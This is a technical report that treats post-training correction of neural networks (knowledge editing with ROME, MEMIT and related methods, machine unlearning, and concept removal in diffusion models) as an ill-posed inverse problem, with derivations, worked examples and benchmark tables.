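# Correcting one behavior in a trained neural network as an ill-posed inverse problem

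## What it means to correct one behavior in a trained network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training adjusts them so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Correcting a behavior means changing the weights after training to remove one fault while leaving the rest of the network's behavior unchanged. Developers want such corrections because many faults are discovered only after release, and retraining from scratch for each one is too expensive.

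In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the example of a language model trained in 2019 and asked who is prime minister of the UK. It might rate "Theresa May" as a likelier answer than "Boris Johnson", who held the office when they wrote. A good correction would make the model prefer Johnson, including when asked "Who is the UK PM?", without changing its answer about which team Lionel Messi plays for. The obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on the corrected example. Mitchell and colleagues report that fine-tuning on one example tends to overfit, so the model still gives the old answer to rephrased questions and its unrelated answers shift. Mixing in the original training data protects the unrelated answers better, but in their experiments the correction still carried over poorly to rephrased questions, and the developer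 has to keep the whole training set available.

We can find out what a network's weights do on a given input by running the network. It is much harder to find weights that produce one desired behavior and otherwise behave as before, and there is no comparable procedure for doing so. Mathematicians call the first task a forward problem and the second an inverse problem. *General theory of inverse problems* (Siltanen, 2014) writes the general case as m = F(x) + ε, where x is the unknown, m is the measurement, ε is measurement error and F is the forward map. In a CT scan, x is the tissue inside a patient, F turns tissue into X-ray shadows, and the inverse problem is to recover the tissue from the shadows. For a trained network, F maps weights to behavior. Most editing methods add a change Δ to one weight matrix W, or to each of a few, so the unknown is Δ.

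The comparison with the scanner is imperfect, because a real body produced the shadows and so a true x exists. In a correction, a specification takes the place of the data. A person writes this specification as a set of inputs and required outputs that define the correction, and there may be no weights that satisfy it.

### When an inverse problem is well-posed

In 1902, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set three conditions for a well-posed problem. According to the description of the textbook *Inverse and Ill-posed Problems Theory and Applications*, he considered problems that violate them to be physically meaningless. TU Berlin's *Hadamard Well-Posedness* reports that mathematicians regarded such problems as pathological for nearly half a century, until Andrey Tikhonov developed a theory for solving them between the 1940s and the 1960s.

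A solution must exist. The demands x = 1 and x = 2, made together, have none.

It must be unique. The equation x₁ + x₂ = 2 has the solutions (1, 1), (0, 2) and infinitely many more.

The solution must also depend continuously on the data, so that a small enough error in the data causes only a small error in the solution. Recovering a function from its running integral violates this condition. Adding sin(10,000t)/100 to the integral changes it by at most 0.01 but changes the recovered function by as much as 100. Higher frequencies can make the ratio between these changes arbitrarily large.

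A problem that fails any of the three conditions is ill-posed. A network has finitely many weights, and a linear system with finitely many unknowns cannot fail the third condition in the strict sense. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (Wang, Valavanis and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a system can still be ill-conditioned, meaning that its solution is stable in principle but small errors in the data can change it greatly. For example, the equations x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ + 1.0001x₂ = 2.0001 have the solution (1, 1), but changing the last number to 2.0002 moves the solution to (0, 2).

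Singular values measure this sensitivity to error. A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different directions, and one can always choose perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions. The singular values are the stretch factors along those directions, about 2 and 0.00005 in the example. Solving the equations undoes the stretch by dividing by these factors, so any error along the weakly stretched direction is multiplied by 20,000. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, here about 40,000. If a singular value is exactly zero, the data carry no information about that direction, and the solution is not unique.

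When no x satisfies every equation, least squares picks the x that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, which for x = 1 and x = 2 is 1.5. If many answers do equally well, one can take the shortest, which for x₁ + x₂ = 2 is (1, 1). The Moore-Penrose inverse gives this shortest least-squares solution, as Haltmeier and Nguyen (2020) describe in *Regularization of Inverse Problems by Neural Networks*. It still magnifies errors, because it divides by the small singular values. Regularization addresses this by adding a preference or constraint that selects one stable solution, though that solution fits the specification less exactly. The regularization strength, λ, sets how much the preference counts.

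An answer can also exist without being useful. The value 1.5 satisfies neither demand. If the demands were two facts that a network should output, a halfway compromise might produce neither.

### Editing, unlearning and repair

Researchers pursue at least three kinds of correction. Knowledge editing changes a fact, as in the prime minister example. Behavior repair fixes a network's outputs on given inputs, whether or not a fact is involved. For example, if an image classifier mislabels certain road signs, the developer supplies the right labels. Mitchell and colleagues describe such repairs as patches to a deployed model. In both tasks, someone can write down the desired outputs.

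Unlearning is harder to define. In its original meaning, it removes the influence of particular training data, for instance because a person has asked a company to delete their records. The data to be forgotten are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data are the retain set. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) formalizes the task as a game between a service provider and its users, in which the provider must produce a model that could plausibly have come from training without the deleted data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual goal retrain equivalence, which means that the unlearned model should make the same predictions, within a tolerance, as a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

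People also use "unlearning" for removing a capability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, or for getting a model to stop discussing some person. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to this. They want "machine unlearning" to mean only retrain equivalence for a precisely specified forget set, and they would give other names to refusal training, overwriting a fact, and lowering the probability of certain outputs. They are equally concerned about evidence. Many benchmarks count a model as having forgotten something when it fails to give the reference answer, so a model that refuses every question passes.

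They illustrate the difference with a developer who trained a model, without permission, on another company's worked mathematical solutions and must now make the model unlearn them. A model that declines to answer the questions in that dataset may still have all the general mathematical skill it gained from the solutions. Retraining without the data would have removed that skill, unless the model could have learned it from other data. By the same standard, if another document in the retain set holds the same information, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give the answer, and a low score on the forget questions would be a sign of failure.

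The practical objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model to find out what it would have done. Yoon and colleagues concede the cost but reply that it does not change what a developer is claiming. A developer without a retrained model should say what is standing in for it, or make a weaker claim. That seems right, but researchers still use the terms differently. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, sort methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. They classify gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set, as removal, while Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression because it does not guarantee a match with the retrained model.

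The data of the inverse problem depend on this distinction. In editing, the data are a list of wanted outputs. In unlearning proper, they are the outputs of a model that nobody has trained, and it may not be possible to compute them from what the developer has kept. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that one trained model can correspond to different retrained models after the same deletion. In capability removal, the limits of the capability have to be defined by a policy rather than a dataset.

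### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Computing a correction requires a forward map simple enough to invert, and most editing methods for language models get this map from the feed-forward layers. Nearly all language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

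Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading a feed-forward layer as a lookup. Each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second matrix is a value that makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the text fragments that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every sampled key, such as fragments about television shows or fragments ending in a range of times. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, the word a value promoted most matched the word that actually followed the key's strongest fragment only about 3.5% of the time, which is a loose link but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

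The same experiments are evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in one slot. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value contributing to it. Overwriting one row is therefore an unpromising way to change a fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the memory reading as one interpretation of the layer.

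Editing methods use a coarser version, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced along with an editor named ROME. Here a key k is the whole vector that enters the second matrix for a given input, and the value v is the whole vector that the matrix returns. The matrix W stores many pairs at once, spread over all its entries, by making Wk close to v for each pair in the least-squares sense. To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues obscured the name of a fact's subject with random noise, then restored the network's internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, restoring feed-forward outputs at the end of the subject's name raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The effect was strongest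 in the middle layers.

In the prime minister example, the key is roughly the vector that the layer receives once the model has read "the UK", and W + Δ must return a new value for that key. This simplifies the problem considerably, because the network's behavior depends nonlinearly on its weights, but this matrix's output for a fixed key is linear in Δ, so the requirements on Δ form a system of linear equations. However, the system covers only one step of the computation. Meng and colleagues estimate the key by averaging over random text placed before the subject, then search numerically for a value that leads the later layers to the wanted answer. Because the key and value are both estimates, the inverse problem has errors in its data from the start.

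### Measuring a correction

Three measurements have become standard. Efficacy, which Mitchell and colleagues call reliability, is success on the edited prompt. Generality is success on paraphrases of that prompt. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the answer does not change, although papers differ on how to count this and on which prompts qualify as unrelated. A failure of locality is a side effect, a change in behavior that is not part of the specification.

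Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for editing methods to insert. They chose false statements so that the model would not already favor them. An edit counts as effective if the model then assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. To test locality, they asked about neighboring subjects, for which the true answer should still be more probable. Their results on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, were as follows, in percent.

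| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The three methods are indistinguishable by efficacy alone. Plain fine-tuning got every edit right but damaged nearly 90% of the neighboring answers. Capping the weight changes preserved the neighboring answers, but the edits then failed on about half of the paraphrases.

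Locality scores deserve some suspicion because they depend on which prompts the tester picks. The requirement to "otherwise behave as before" covers every possible input, but any test checks only a few of them. On an older benchmark that used randomly drawn unrelated facts, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL scored 23.2% and the unedited model scored 24.2%, so fine-tuning looked harmless. On CounterFact's neighboring subjects, fine-tuning lowered the same model's score from 78.1% to 40.4%.

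### Where the inverse-problem reading comes from

Research on inverse problems often involves neural networks, but the unknown is usually something other than the network's weights. Haltmeier and Nguyen study networks that reconstruct medical images, and Wang and colleagues recover a network's input from its output. This report treats the weights as the unknown and a correction as the inversion, an interpretation that combines ideas from several fields.

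Yu and colleagues call retrain equivalence "an ill-posed target" for methods that use only gradients from the forget set, because models trained on the same data in different orders diverge under the same unlearning procedure. They mean that these methods cannot reliably reach the goal, which is a looser sense of "ill-posed" than Hadamard's. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) calls editing "severely underspecified", so that it is hard to say whether an edited model behaves properly. This is close to a failure of uniqueness, but the difficulty is in defining the right behavior, which comes before finding the weights that produce it.

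More often, papers use the tools of inverse problems without the name. *DOW-KE* (2026) describes the standard weight update as regularized least squares over the keys to change and the keys to preserve. *Moir* (2026) solves for the smallest weight change that meets the requirements exactly, and proves when that change is unique. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tracks a condition number over long runs of edits and suggests that over-amplified weak directions contribute to poor results early on. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) stabilizes a matrix inversion with what it calls Tikhonov regularization, and *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) derives how stronger regularization makes a model harder to edit. Each paper addresses one part of the problem that Hadamard's conditions describe. Unlearning and editing have separate benchmarks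 and mostly separate theory, so the claim that they fail in related ways comes from the inverse-problem reading and has to be argued case by case.

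## Writing a correction as a system of equations

The usual way to turn a wanted fact into equations is locate-then-edit. This method picks a weight matrix W that seems to supply the fact, works out what W should return when the fact's subject comes up, and computes the weight change Δ from a formula. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) makes one edit at a time this way. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to make thousands of edits at once, under the name MEMIT.

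### From a wanted answer to a linear equation

The first step in correcting the model that still names Theresa May as prime minister is to choose a layer to edit. To find a good one in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token (a word or piece of a word). Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and generality peaked at the 18th layer.

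The second step is to run the model on text ending in "the UK" and read the key at the last token, averaging over 20 short random openings. Without the openings, a combined score for efficacy, generality and locality fell from 89.2 to 86.1. The decisive word sometimes comes before the last token, such as "Mitsubishi" when the model recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, or "Windows" when it recalls who makes Windows Media Player.

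The key contains nothing about prime ministers because the text stops at the name. An edit to the UK's capital or currency would use the same key. The new value therefore has to change the prime minister and keep whatever else the layer contributes about the UK.

The third step is to find that value by solving a small optimization problem. With the weights fixed, the method replaces the layer's output at the last token with a trial vector, runs the rest of the network, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent to make "Boris Johnson" more probable. A second term in the loss penalizes any change in how the model continues "The UK is a", so that the model still treats the UK as a country. ROME stops after 20 gradient steps, or sooner if the loss reaches 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 95% for the wanted answer.

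Call the key k and the new value v. The current weights return Wk, so the residual is e = v − Wk, and the edit has to satisfy Δk = e. For several edits, the keys become the columns of a matrix K1, the values become the columns of V, and the requirement is

ΔK1 = E, where E = V − WK1.

In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600, so W and Δ each have about 10 million entries. One edit gives 1,600 equations for the 10 million unknowns in Δ. Each row of Δ has its own equation in 6,400 unknowns, and a batch of n edits gives each row n equations. If the edit keys are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), an exact solution exists whatever the residuals are. If there are also fewer than 6,400 keys, there are infinitely many exact solutions. The equations therefore don't determine a unique Δ, so every method in this family needs a second criterion to choose one.

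### ROME: an exact fit with the least disturbance

ROME's second criterion is to change the outputs for the preserved keys as little as possible. These keys are sampled from ordinary text and form the columns of K0. The change Δ shifts their outputs by ΔK0, and the sum of the squared shifts is ‖ΔK0‖². For a single row of Δ, this sum equals ΔC0Δᵀ, where C0 = K0K0ᵀ. ROME minimizes ‖ΔK0‖² while satisfying Δk = e exactly.

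This is a standard problem for Lagrange multipliers. At the minimum, any further reduction in the disturbance would break the constraint, and this happens when ΔC0 = ukᵀ for some vector u. Multiplying by the inverse of C0 gives Δ = ukᵀC0⁻¹. Putting this into Δk = e gives u = e / (kᵀC0⁻¹k), and so

Δ = e kᵀC0⁻¹ / (kᵀC0⁻¹k).

The column e is the desired change in the output, and the row kᵀC0⁻¹ determines which inputs trigger it. Their product has rank one, which gives the method its name. For another key k′, such as the one for France, the layer's output shifts by e times the ratio kᵀC0⁻¹k′ / kᵀC0⁻¹k. This ratio is 1 for the edit key itself and close to 0 for keys that have little in common with it. C0⁻¹ gives little weight to directions that are strong in ordinary text, because a change there would disturb many outputs.

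Meng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that training left W as the best least-squares fit to the facts stored in it, which is hard to check. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) derive the same formula without this assumption, because they compare the new outputs on the preserved keys with the current weights' outputs. The formula still requires C0 to be invertible. For GPT-2 XL, that takes at least 6,400 linearly independent preserved keys, and in practice editors sample far more.

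### An example with two weights

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, so Δ is a pair (a, b). The preserved keys are (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which give C0 = diag(1, 0.01). Ordinary text therefore activates the first input strongly and the second very weakly. The edit key is (1, 0.1) and the residual is 1.

An edit is exact if a + 0.1b = 1. This equation describes a line, and every point on it is an exact edit. Here are three of them.

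| Δ | Shift on (1, 0) | Shift on (0, 0.1) | Disturbance ΔC0Δᵀ | Length of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.990, 0.099) | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| (0.5, 5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| (0, 10) | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |

The first is the shortest exact solution, which the Moore-Penrose inverse returns. The second is ROME's solution. Since C0⁻¹ = diag(1, 100), kᵀC0⁻¹ is (1, 10) and kᵀC0⁻¹k is 2, so the formula gives (1, 10) / 2 = (0.5, 5). The third puts the whole change on the input that ordinary text rarely uses, which leaves the output for one preserved key unchanged and shifts the output for the other by the full amount.

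The middle solution disturbs least because the edit key is the sum of the two preserved keys. The shifts on those two keys must therefore add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. However, the weight change is five times as long as necessary. Meng and colleagues describe their formula as constrained least squares. In terms of an inverse problem, it is again the shortest exact solution, but with length weighted by C0, so that steps in some directions count more than steps in others.

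### MEMIT: an approximate fit to many edits

MEMIT drops the demand for exactness. It minimizes the error on the edits and the disturbance to the preserved keys together:

‖ΔK1 − E‖² + λ‖ΔK0‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives (ΔK1 − E)K1ᵀ + λΔC0 = 0. Collecting the terms in Δ gives Δ(K1K1ᵀ + λC0) = EK1ᵀ, and therefore

Δ = EK1ᵀ(K1K1ᵀ + λC0)⁻¹.

For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues use slightly different notation, defining C0 as λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of keys. Their typical λ is 15,000, which gives the old knowledge the same weight as 15,000 average keys.

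"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" used MEMIT to insert 10,000 false facts from CounterFact into GPT-J in one batch. Efficacy was 98.9% and generality 88.6%, but locality fell from 83.5% to 73.7%, which means the edit damaged about one neighboring answer in ten. This is still a good result for a method that treats part of a deep network as a linear memory. The run took 7.4 hours, including 6.5 hours of searching for target values, so most of the computation in an edit goes into writing down the equations rather than solving them.

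### One objective with different weights

ROME and MEMIT look like different algorithms, but they solve the same problem with different priorities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the objective with a weight on each part:

λ₁‖ΔK1 − E‖² + λ₂‖ΔK0‖².

Only the ratio λ = λ₂/λ₁ affects the answer. Liu and colleagues show what happens at the extremes by rewriting MEMIT's formula in an equivalent form, where I is the identity matrix:

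Δ = E(K1ᵀC0⁻¹K1 + λI)⁻¹K1ᵀC0⁻¹.

As λ₁ grows without limit, λ goes to zero and the edits become exact. With a single edit key, this gives ROME's formula. As λ₂ grows without limit, the preserved keys take absolute priority, and the update resembles that of AlphaEdit, which confines Δ to directions orthogonal to the preserved keys. With equal weights, the problem is ordinary least squares on the old and new keys together, as *The Labyrinth and the Thread* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents it.

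For a single edit, let s = kᵀC0⁻¹k. Then MEMIT's Δ is ROME's Δ multiplied by s/(s + λ), so both methods change the weights in the same direction, but MEMIT makes only part of the correction.

Gupta and colleagues compared ROME and MEMIT on 1,000 CounterFact facts, restricting both to one layer and using a more stable version of ROME. On GPT-J they scored almost the same, with generality of 97.3% for ROME and 97.1% for MEMIT, and locality of 81.9% and 82.1%. On Llama-2 7B, MEMIT's generality was five points lower than ROME's, at 91.7%, and its locality was two points higher, at 82.8%, as one would expect from an edit that stops short of its target.

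Gupta and colleagues also extended the exact version to batches, using the formula above with λ = 0, and named the result EMMET. They had hoped that exact edits would do less collateral damage, but in batches of 256 on Llama-2 7B, EMMET and MEMIT degraded the model about equally on four language tasks, including sentiment classification and paraphrase detection. They suspect this is because the key k is an average that only approximates the vectors real prompts produce, so fitting it exactly gains nothing.

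That is plausible, but there is also an algebraic reason. The version of EMMET that Gupta and colleagues ran was not exact. They added 0.1 to each diagonal entry of K1ᵀC0⁻¹K1 to keep the inversion numerically stable, and the rewritten formula shows that this turns EMMET into MEMIT with a smaller λ. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* lists the stabilized single-edit formula for ROME, in which the added constant and the preservation weight likewise affect the size of the correction only through their product. The added constant would also explain why EMMET needs a larger preservation weight than MEMIT to reach the same peak performance, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to EMMET's stricter constraint. With a constant of 0.1, the weight should have to be ten times as large. In an exact edit, the weight would have no effect, because multiplying C0 by a number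 leaves the exact formula unchanged. At their largest batch size, 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL also has more edit keys than a key has entries, so the keys cannot be independent and an exact fit is generally impossible.

### What the linear system leaves out

Solving Δk = e guarantees that the layer returns v for the averaged key, but not that v is the right value. When ROME edited GPT-2 XL to say that Microsoft had developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the edited model wrote that Microsoft had long used it as a standard for Microsoft Office. The output reflected the new developer but no longer described the product as a game, despite a term in the loss meant to prevent this. MEMIT restricts the search for a target further. On GPT-J, it caps the change to the hidden state at three quarters of that state's original length, so the target for a difficult fact may already be a compromise before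 the equation is solved.

The specification also covers less than the sentence that expresses it. An edit to "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" uses the key for Tim Cook. "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" has a different subject and a different key, and Meng and colleagues say it needs a separate edit.

If an edit changes only one layer, the keys entering that layer don't change and the linear equation holds exactly, but the nonlinear layers after it may amplify a small shift or suppress a large one. ‖ΔK0‖² weights all squared shifts equally, so it is only a proxy for the change in behavior. Over long runs of edits, *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* found periods when its editor, GEDIT, disturbed the preserved keys more than a competing editor did but still had better locality. The paper attributes this to GEDIT's protection of the directions in which ordinary keys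 are strongest.

When several layers are edited, each edit changes the keys and residuals for the layers after it. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J in order. It makes a sixth of the required change at the first layer, a fifth of the remainder at the next, and so on until it makes all of the remaining change at the last. After each edit, it runs the model again to collect the new keys and residuals. This produces six linear systems, each of which depends on the solutions to the earlier ones, and no single formula gives the optimum for all six together. Liu and colleagues therefore prove that edits made one by one can match a joint solution only for cases where the layers do not interact in this way.

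Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT could make a batch of up to 4,096 edits in a single layer of GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama-2 7B. For larger batches, spreading the edits over several layers helped in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL but not in Llama-2 7B. They point out that MEMIT's rule for dividing the change among layers is imperfect, but that nobody had yet proposed another.

Finally, C0 depends on a sample of text. Nobody can list the keys for everything a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia articles and collected 100,000 keys, one per token, whether or not the token was part of a subject's name. Later papers describe the sample differently. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* reports 100,000 sentences, which yield about 40 million keys, while Wang and colleagues report 100,000 subject-relation-object triples.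 In each case the preserved keys come from encyclopedic prose, so an edit protects a model's ability to write computer code, for example, only to the extent that code produces similar keys.

The two-input example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a line of code produces the key (0, 1), which uses the second input ten times as strongly as any key in the sample. The shortest edit shifts the output for this key by about 0.1, while ROME's edit, which disturbs the sampled keys least, shifts it by 5.

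## When removing a behavior conflicts with keeping the rest

ROME and MEMIT always return a weight change because they penalize disturbance to the preserved keys but don't forbid it. A developer might instead require new outputs for the edit keys and exactly the old outputs for the preserved keys. The weight change Δ must then satisfy both ΔK1 = E and ΔK0 = 0, and such a Δ may not exist.

### When an edit can leave the preserved keys alone

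Suppose an edit key k is in the span of the preserved keys, meaning that it is a weighted sum k = K0a for some vector of weights a. Any Δ that leaves the layer's outputs for the preserved keys unchanged has ΔK0 = 0, so Δk = ΔK0a = 0 and the output for k cannot change either. The same argument applies to combinations of edit keys. If K1b = K0a for some a and b, then Eb = ΔK1b = ΔK0a = 0. An exact solution therefore requires Eb = 0 whenever K1b is in the span of the preserved keys.

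This condition is also sufficient. Let Δ map every vector K0a + K1b to Eb, and every vector perpendicular to all the keys to zero. This definition is consistent because two ways of writing the same vector give the same output. If K0a + K1b = K0a′ + K1b′, then K1(b − b′) lies in the span of K0's columns, so the condition gives E(b − b′) = 0 and therefore Eb = Eb′. All this is ordinary linear algebra, not a finding from the editing literature.

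A single edit can leave every preserved output unchanged only if its key k has a nonzero component k⊥ perpendicular to the span of the preserved keys. In that case, Δ = e k⊥ᵀ / ‖k⊥‖² makes the edit and preserves those outputs. In the two-input example, if (1, 0) is the only preserved key, the edit key (1, 0.1) has k⊥ = (0, 0.1), so Δ = (0, 10). If (0, 0.1) is also a preserved key, the two preserved keys span the whole plane, and only Δ = 0 leaves both of their outputs unchanged.

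Real editing methods are usually in the second situation. ROME needs C0 to be invertible, which is true exactly when the preserved keys span the whole space. Every nonzero Δ then changes the layer's output for at least one preserved key, so the developer can limit this side effect but not avoid it. For one exact edit, the smallest possible disturbance is ‖e‖² / (kᵀC0⁻¹k), or 0.5 in the example. It is small when the edit key has a large component along directions that ordinary text rarely uses.

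AlphaEdit confines Δ to the null space of the preserved keys. If those keys span the whole space, the exact null space contains only the zero change, so the method has to treat some weakly used directions as unused. In *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, Wang and colleagues tested this approximation by editing Llama-3 many times, fitting each update only to the newest fact and the preserved keys. When they kept the preserved-key terms in the update formula, the model scored 0.846 on a sentiment task, compared with 0.831 before editing. When they dropped those terms, which would be zero in a true null space, the score fell to zero. The errors had accumulated over many edits, so this drop doesn't measure the damage from a single edit.

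### One subject, several new facts

Two edits in a specification can also conflict with each other. Suppose the developer wants to update both the UK's prime minister and its monarch. Both edits use the key for "the UK" but require different values. With b = (1, −1), K1b is zero, which lies in the span of any set of keys, so the condition requires the two residuals to be equal. They aren't, so no exact solution exists even if the developer preserves nothing. The least-squares fit returns the average of the two values.

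Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested how well MEMIT handles a batch of edits about the same subject. They invented 100 facts about one man, John Smith, such as the name of his doctoral advisor, and made a second set that assigned the same relations and answers to 100 different people. MEMIT's efficacy on the John Smith facts dropped sharply with two edits in a batch and was below 50% with ten. With all 100, it was between 27% and 38% on four models, compared with at least 99% when each fact was about a different person.

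Locality on the John Smith facts was 98% or higher, compared with 82% to 93% for distinct subjects. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the low success rate, since an edit that barely takes effect disturbs little else. The averaging would contribute, because residuals that point in different directions partly cancel. A high locality score is therefore evidence of a good edit only if efficacy is also high.

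Keys that are similar but not identical can also cause problems. The key for a subject changes slightly with the words before it, as in "The name of the doctoral advisor of John Smith". Dong and colleagues compared batches with average distances between keys of about 0, 10 and 25, and found that efficacy was lower when the keys were closer. An exact solution may exist for keys that differ slightly, but Δ must then turn a small difference in input into a large difference in output.

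MEMIT-Merge reduces this conflict by searching for one value that leads the later layers to all the wanted answers about a subject, which is possible because those layers also use the rest of the question. With 100 facts per batch, it raised efficacy to between 51% and 71%. Part of the conflict therefore came from how MEMIT set up the equations. It searched for each value separately and then required one key to produce all of them, although a shared value could have produced several of the answers. Merging cannot help when two edits give different answers to the same question, as may happen when a fact changes again later.

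### The concept-entanglement theorem

Removing a whole concept raises a similar problem, even without a list of keys and values. A text-to-image diffusion model generates an image by removing random noise step by step, guided by a written prompt. A developer might want such a model to stop drawing horses but keep drawing donkeys. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) that no method can do this perfectly if the model's representations of the two animals overlap.

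They record a prompt's activation, meaning the vector of internal values it produces, at one cross-attention layer, where the text influences the image. The horse region is the set of activations from all prompts that produce a horse. They extend each concept's region by a radius ρ and define four quantities:

- κ is the fraction of the target's extended region, by volume, that also belongs to other concepts.
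- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- γ is an upper limit on how far the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts, on average.
- L limits how sharply the output can change: if an activation moves by a distance d, the probability of drawing the target changes by at most Ld.

The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

The proof starts with a prompt that produces a horse with probability 1. After the edit, the probability is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε, and the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. Prompts for other concepts whose activations lie in the shared part of the horse region are supposed to move at least as far. If they make up a fraction κ of all prompts for other concepts, the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/L. So if κ is above zero, ε and γ cannot both be zero.

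The last two steps need assumptions that are hard to defend. One is that the share of other prompts landing in the overlap is at least κ, an assumption Wang and colleagues state only in the appendix with the full proof. But κ is the share of the horse region that lies in the overlap, and the overlap can be a far smaller share of everything else. Their vocabulary has 64 concepts besides horse. If only the seven neighbors they found for horse overlap with it, at most 11% of the other prompts can land there, while they estimate κ at 0.81. The bound would be more plausible if γ averaged over close neighbors only.

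The other assumption is that a donkey prompt in the overlap has to move. If it never produces a horse, removing horses does not require any change to it. The proof extends the minimum movement from horse activations to everything within ρ of them "by continuity", which assumes much of what the theorem is meant to show. The minimum may also be small. If a horse prompt and a donkey prompt are a distance d apart and the model reliably draws the right animal for each, L must be at least 1/d, so the required movement (1 − ε)/L is at most d. The bound therefore weakens as the two concepts get closer, as long as the model can still distinguish them.

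### How thirteen methods compare with the bound

The experiments are better evidence of a conflict than the proof is. Wang and colleagues applied thirteen unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4, with dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as targets. They estimated κ as the share of a target's activations that lie close to some neighbor's activation, which gave 0.77 to 0.89 for the animals and 0.27 for castle. An image classifier then checked the results. In the table, "target removed" is the percentage of images from prompts naming the target that no longer show it. "Neighbors kept" is accuracy on related concepts as a percentage of the original model's accuracy. Both are averages over the targets.

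| Method | Target removed | Neighbors kept |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron (no castle) | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 |

No method removed more than 90% of the target while keeping more than 80% of the neighbors. Methods that kept neighbors also tended to fail on prompts that suggest the target without naming it. After SEOT, prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack" still produced the target 24.5% of the time, compared with 3.5% after STEREO. The damage was mostly limited to neighbors, since twelve of the thirteen methods kept over 85% of accuracy on unrelated concepts.

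However, much of this damage is avoidable. UCE beats EDiff on both averages, and CPE beats SalUn, RECE and AdvUnlearn on both. Castle has the lowest κ of the five, yet STEREO kept only 32% of its neighbors. SEOT kept 98% of them while removing 98% of castles.

The results follow κ to some extent. Across the five original targets and five later ones, only castle and snake, which have the lowest κ estimates, passed both thresholds. STEREO kept fewer neighbors as κ rose, down to 1.8% for dog. Averaged over four methods, though, the five later targets show only a slight trend, from 65.0% of neighbors kept for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for car (κ = 0.83).

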